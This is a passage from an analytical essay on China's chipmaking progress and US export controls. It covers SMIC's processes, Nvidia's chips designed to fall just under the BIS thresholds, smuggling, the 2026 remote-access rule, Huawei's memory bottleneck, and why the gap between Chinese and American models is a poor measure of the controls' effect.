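Liang ended the pause. He had left TSMC in 2009 after losing a promotion, then helped Samsung jump from 28 nm straight to 14 nm and beat TSMC to FinFET chips. He joined SMIC in 2017 on condition that he could bring 200 hand-picked engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. According to the video, he raised the yield of SMIC's 28 nm process from 60% to over 80%, then skipped ahead to 14 nm and reached 95%. Jon Y cautions that "teams - not people - ship chips".

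In the script, Jon Y calls 7 nm the last node possible with DUV. SMIC's N+3 process still belongs to that generation, so it hasn't proved him wrong yet, but N+4 would.

Hiring may help China less from now on. Jon Y says chip companies have become much more compartmentalised since Liang's defections, so each engineer knows less of the whole process. But the knowledge already in China is spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its domestic rival Hua Hong on government orders, which makes sanctions on SMIC alone less effective.

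Espionage is the other obvious explanation for China's progress. When asked what he would do in Xi Jinping's place, Jon Y said he would contact every Chinese national with family back home and ask them for recipes and suppliers. He had been reading about Yugoslavia's nuclear weapons programme, whose scientists drew up lists of things they needed the secret police to obtain.

But he doesn't think secrets are enough. He said East Germany and the Soviet Union had a "conveyor belt of secrets", yet the Soviets could never mass-produce. The record broadly supports him. According to Marotz's *On the way to world class* (2021), East Germany spent billions on research and also used industrial espionage, but when it presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, the West was already developing four-megabit chips. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, doubts that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was very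 good at industrial spying. The historian Chris Miller says in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that the Soviets copied American chips successfully but lacked a large civilian market to pay for the next generation.

China has that market. It is also making chips in ways it couldn't simply have copied from TSMC. Dwarkesh Patel asked how espionage could explain chips made by a different process, and Jon Y agreed that "It has to be something else." This argument is weaker for SMIC's first 7 nm chips, because TSMC had a DUV recipe that SMIC could have stolen, than for N+3, which reaches the density of TSMC's N6 using a method TSMC never used.

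Jon Y thinks chemistry is the part of chipmaking China will find hardest to replace. He told Stratechery that Chinese textbooks cover the basic concepts of chipmaking well. But staff at Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka spend decades on a single family of chemicals, and the companies tune each photoresist to one customer's process. He said China is so far behind that he can't imagine anyone catching up with Japan.

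## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Jon Y has not estimated how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI in any of his interviews, and searches for later comments from him on Nvidia's chips for China, Huawei's AI chips or Chinese AI models found none. Other people's figures show fairly clearly that China is short of AI computing power, but they provide much less evidence of how far the shortage has held back its models.

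### What Jon Y has said about AI

In August 2023, Jon Y told the podcast Hear This Idea that he was sceptical about artificial general intelligence and didn't know what the term meant. "I think it's a moving goalpost," he said. He said people in Taiwan don't feel Silicon Valley's hype, and that TSMC's staff worry about getting this year's chips out. He would take more notice if an AI company, rather than Apple, became the launch customer for a new TSMC process.

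The hosts also asked whether politics would slow progress in hardware. Jon Y found that hard to answer, but said that so far things had happened whenever there was money for them, and that the money could vanish at any moment. He was talking about the whole industry, so his answer is little evidence about China. He discussed Chinese AI directly in October 2024, in a short exchange about whether China could pool its chips.

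### How Nvidia designed around the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the A100's speed.

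Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and keeping the arithmetic speed the same. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. The A800 met both conditions. Exporters also had to notify BIS about chips in a band below those thresholds, which started at 2,400 points for most chips and at 1,600 for chips with at least 3.2 points per square millimetre.

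| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Points per mm² | Status in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Restricted in 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted in 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free of the 2023 limits |

The H20 fell 32 points below the notification band. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing and policy, called this "the typical game", in which the government draws a line and companies make new chips right below it.

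In the October 2023 episode that Pagoda Capital News transcribed, Dylan Patel doubted that anyone could still make a version for China that performed anything like the original chip. Doug O'Laughlin thought Nvidia might find something clever, but that the result would be "very mediocre". But a year later, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that China was getting more than a million H20s a year.

Their prediction about arithmetic performance was right. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's. But O'Laughlin had called a limit on memory bandwidth "the killer", and the 2023 thresholds contain no such limit. Nvidia gave the H20 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Jon Y, who saw memory as the main bottleneck for AI chips, had also said that inference would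 account for much of the cost. On that view, the rule limited arithmetic when memory mattered more, at least for inference.

Dylan Patel still thought in 2024 that the United States was controlling chips "quite effectively", but not chipmaking tools. He complained that the two sets of rules were inconsistent. If Washington wants Chinese companies to keep buying American chips, it has to let them buy something better than they can make at home. Yet Chinese fabs could import tools good enough to make Huawei's Ascend 910B, which he put at roughly 400 trillion operations a second, while Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion.

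### Smuggling and rented chips

In 2024, Dylan Patel still thought the number of chips anyone could smuggle into China was "quite small", though he said some were arriving through Singapore, Malaysia and other countries.

A later estimate is higher. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), which summarizes an interview with Tim Fist of the Washington think tank, estimates that about 100,000 restricted chips were smuggled in 2024, worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. That is a tenth of the number of H20s sold legally, but if most were H100s, they had as much arithmetic power as about 670,000 H20s. The estimate is rough, and prosecutions confirm only part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

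The 2023 rules also left Chinese companies free to rent chips in data centres abroad. That gap remained for three years, until BIS announced a rule on remote access in November 2026 (BIS, 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the rule works. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million points on the scale used for the chip scores above, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres. Those already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

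The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears people will divert them from those countries. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### Could China pool its chips?

Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2024 what the point of the controls was if China could still get so many chips. Dylan Patel answered that China hadn't put them in one place. American labs were training on clusters of about 100,000 chips. The best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000, even though the country was getting more than a million foreign chips a year and making several hundred thousand of its own.

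He thought that if Beijing combined them, a single Chinese project could match any individual US lab in 2025 or 2026, and could train a model with 10²⁷ operations by 2026 using only foreign chips. The arithmetic holds up, since a million H20s running at 40% of their peak would finish that training in about six and a half months.

Power wouldn't be an obstacle either. Dylan Patel said China could build a gigawatt data centre in perhaps six months, and that outsiders might not notice. One aluminium plant there uses more than five gigawatts, so the government could shut down a plant like that and use its electricity for AI.

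The first of Jon Y's two objections was that a "monstrous thing" of that size would get attention, and somebody would then put a worm in it that made one chip after another go off in the middle of the big training run. Dylan Patel doubted it would be that simple, since the operators could cut the system off from outside networks. That would help, but Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz were also isolated, and the Stuxnet worm still reached them. Jon Y didn't say who would attack or how, so his objection is more a reason for Beijing to be nervous than a forecast.

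His second objection was that the government would put "an idiot bureaucrat at the top" who would start thinking about politics, leaving the whole national effort with a single point of failure. Dylan Patel largely accepted this. He had just wondered whether centralising would mean crushing companies like DeepSeek, which were doing well without obvious state direction, and he agreed that a single project would try fewer ideas. He still thought the gains from scale were immense.

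Jon Y's second point seems stronger because it applies even if nobody attacks, and it also fits what China has done so far. Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes several large internet companies getting about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, which is closer to rationing chips than pooling them.

Pooling would also achieve less now than in 2024, because American supply has grown so much faster.

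### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

The research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's AI chip production with Nvidia's in 2026, counting each chip as the number of H100s with the same arithmetic power.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range. A US lab that buys 4% of Nvidia's chips will get more computing power than Huawei produces in total.

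The Council on Foreign Relations estimated similar shares for Huawei, at about 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It deliberately assumed very high Chinese production, including four million chips in 2027, but Huawei's share still falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster. The best version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

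Huawei can get far more processors than it can use. In 2024 Dylan Patel estimated that SMIC could process 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with 50 to 80 good chips on each. That would be more than a million chips a month, although he said most of the capacity went to phones. Even if his estimate was several times too high, 1.5 million AI chips a year is small by comparison.

What Huawei lacks is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified HBM as the bottleneck, and Epoch AI agrees. Without enough of it, as ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains, a processor often sits idle waiting for data. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company copes:

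| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips use a slower kind of memory, and another third depend on foreign HBM that Huawei can no longer buy legally. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 restrictions took effect. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had also stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC-made processors by getting around the controls.

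Because of these stockpiles, Huawei's recent output makes China's own industry look stronger than it is. The stockpiles have also delayed the effect of the HBM controls. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory to run out in 2026. It estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. If Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide, the 2028 figure would rise to about 11%.

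The forecast isn't entirely independent of Dylan Patel's work, since Epoch AI takes its figures for Chinese HBM production from SemiAnalysis. The same Chinese-only output would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory bandwidth instead. HBM is scarce everywhere, so Huawei would probably still be short of it without the controls, though it wouldn't have to rely on smugglers.

### Beijing is now blocking Nvidia too

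The US government has changed its policy on Nvidia's chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 exports broke the rules on Chinese supercomputers, according to the Institute for Progress. It reversed this ban in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their China sales in return for licences. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the deal looked like "political whim" and would be ruinous for export controls.

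President Trump then agreed to sales of the H200, which has the same computing power as an H100 and more memory. BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026. By May it had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July.

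Nvidia finally sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but did not say why. AsiaOne reports that Beijing has restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong.

Those chips have about two-thirds of the total computing power of everything Huawei will make this year. So China's shortage is now partly Beijing's own choice, not solely the result of American controls. The controls may have influenced that choice, since Beijing has good reason not to rely on a chip that Washington has banned, permitted and taxed.

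It also weakens one of the arguments for selling chips to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a debate in which some people want looser controls so that Chinese companies depend on American suppliers, while others say the sales fill gaps that China can't fill itself. The Chinese government also appears to be aware of the first argument.

### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

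The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) goes further, rating China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, though it calls the G7 side dominant in chips and cloud computing. The chip controls may still matter even though Chinese models are this close.

But a large gap in computing power can produce a fairly small gap in time. Suppose the leading lab has *k* times as much computing power as its rival. Both labs increase theirs by a factor of *g* each year, and better methods make each unit of it *a* times as useful. The rival then reaches the leader's present level after

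ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *a*) years.

With illustrative values of 4 for *g* and 3 for *a*, a lab with a fifth of the leader's computing power is about eight months behind, and a lab with a twenty-fifth is about 16 months behind. The formula assumes that both labs know the same methods and that performance depends only on methods and computing power. Still, it shows how a lab can be severely short of computing power and only months behind.

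Several things can shorten the lag further. One is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese lab that distils an American model benefits from computing power it did not buy, so its model may look good partly because American labs have so many chips. The shortage of chips also gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to make training more efficient. Many of the chips Chinese labs use were legal when they bought them, came from stockpiles or are in data centres abroad.

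A model's test scores also don't show how many people a company can serve with it, or how many experiments its researchers had to give up. Dylan Patel said in 2023 that GPT-4 took about 20,000 chips to train, while Microsoft would need hundreds of thousands to offer its Copilot assistant. A country short of chips might keep up on benchmarks for years and still struggle to put AI into wide use.

The most direct evidence of harm to a Chinese model is a failed training run. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI attributes the failure to Huawei's software, which it describes as far less mature than Nvidia's. The failure presumably delayed DeepSeek, but the company still had Nvidia chips and went back to using them.
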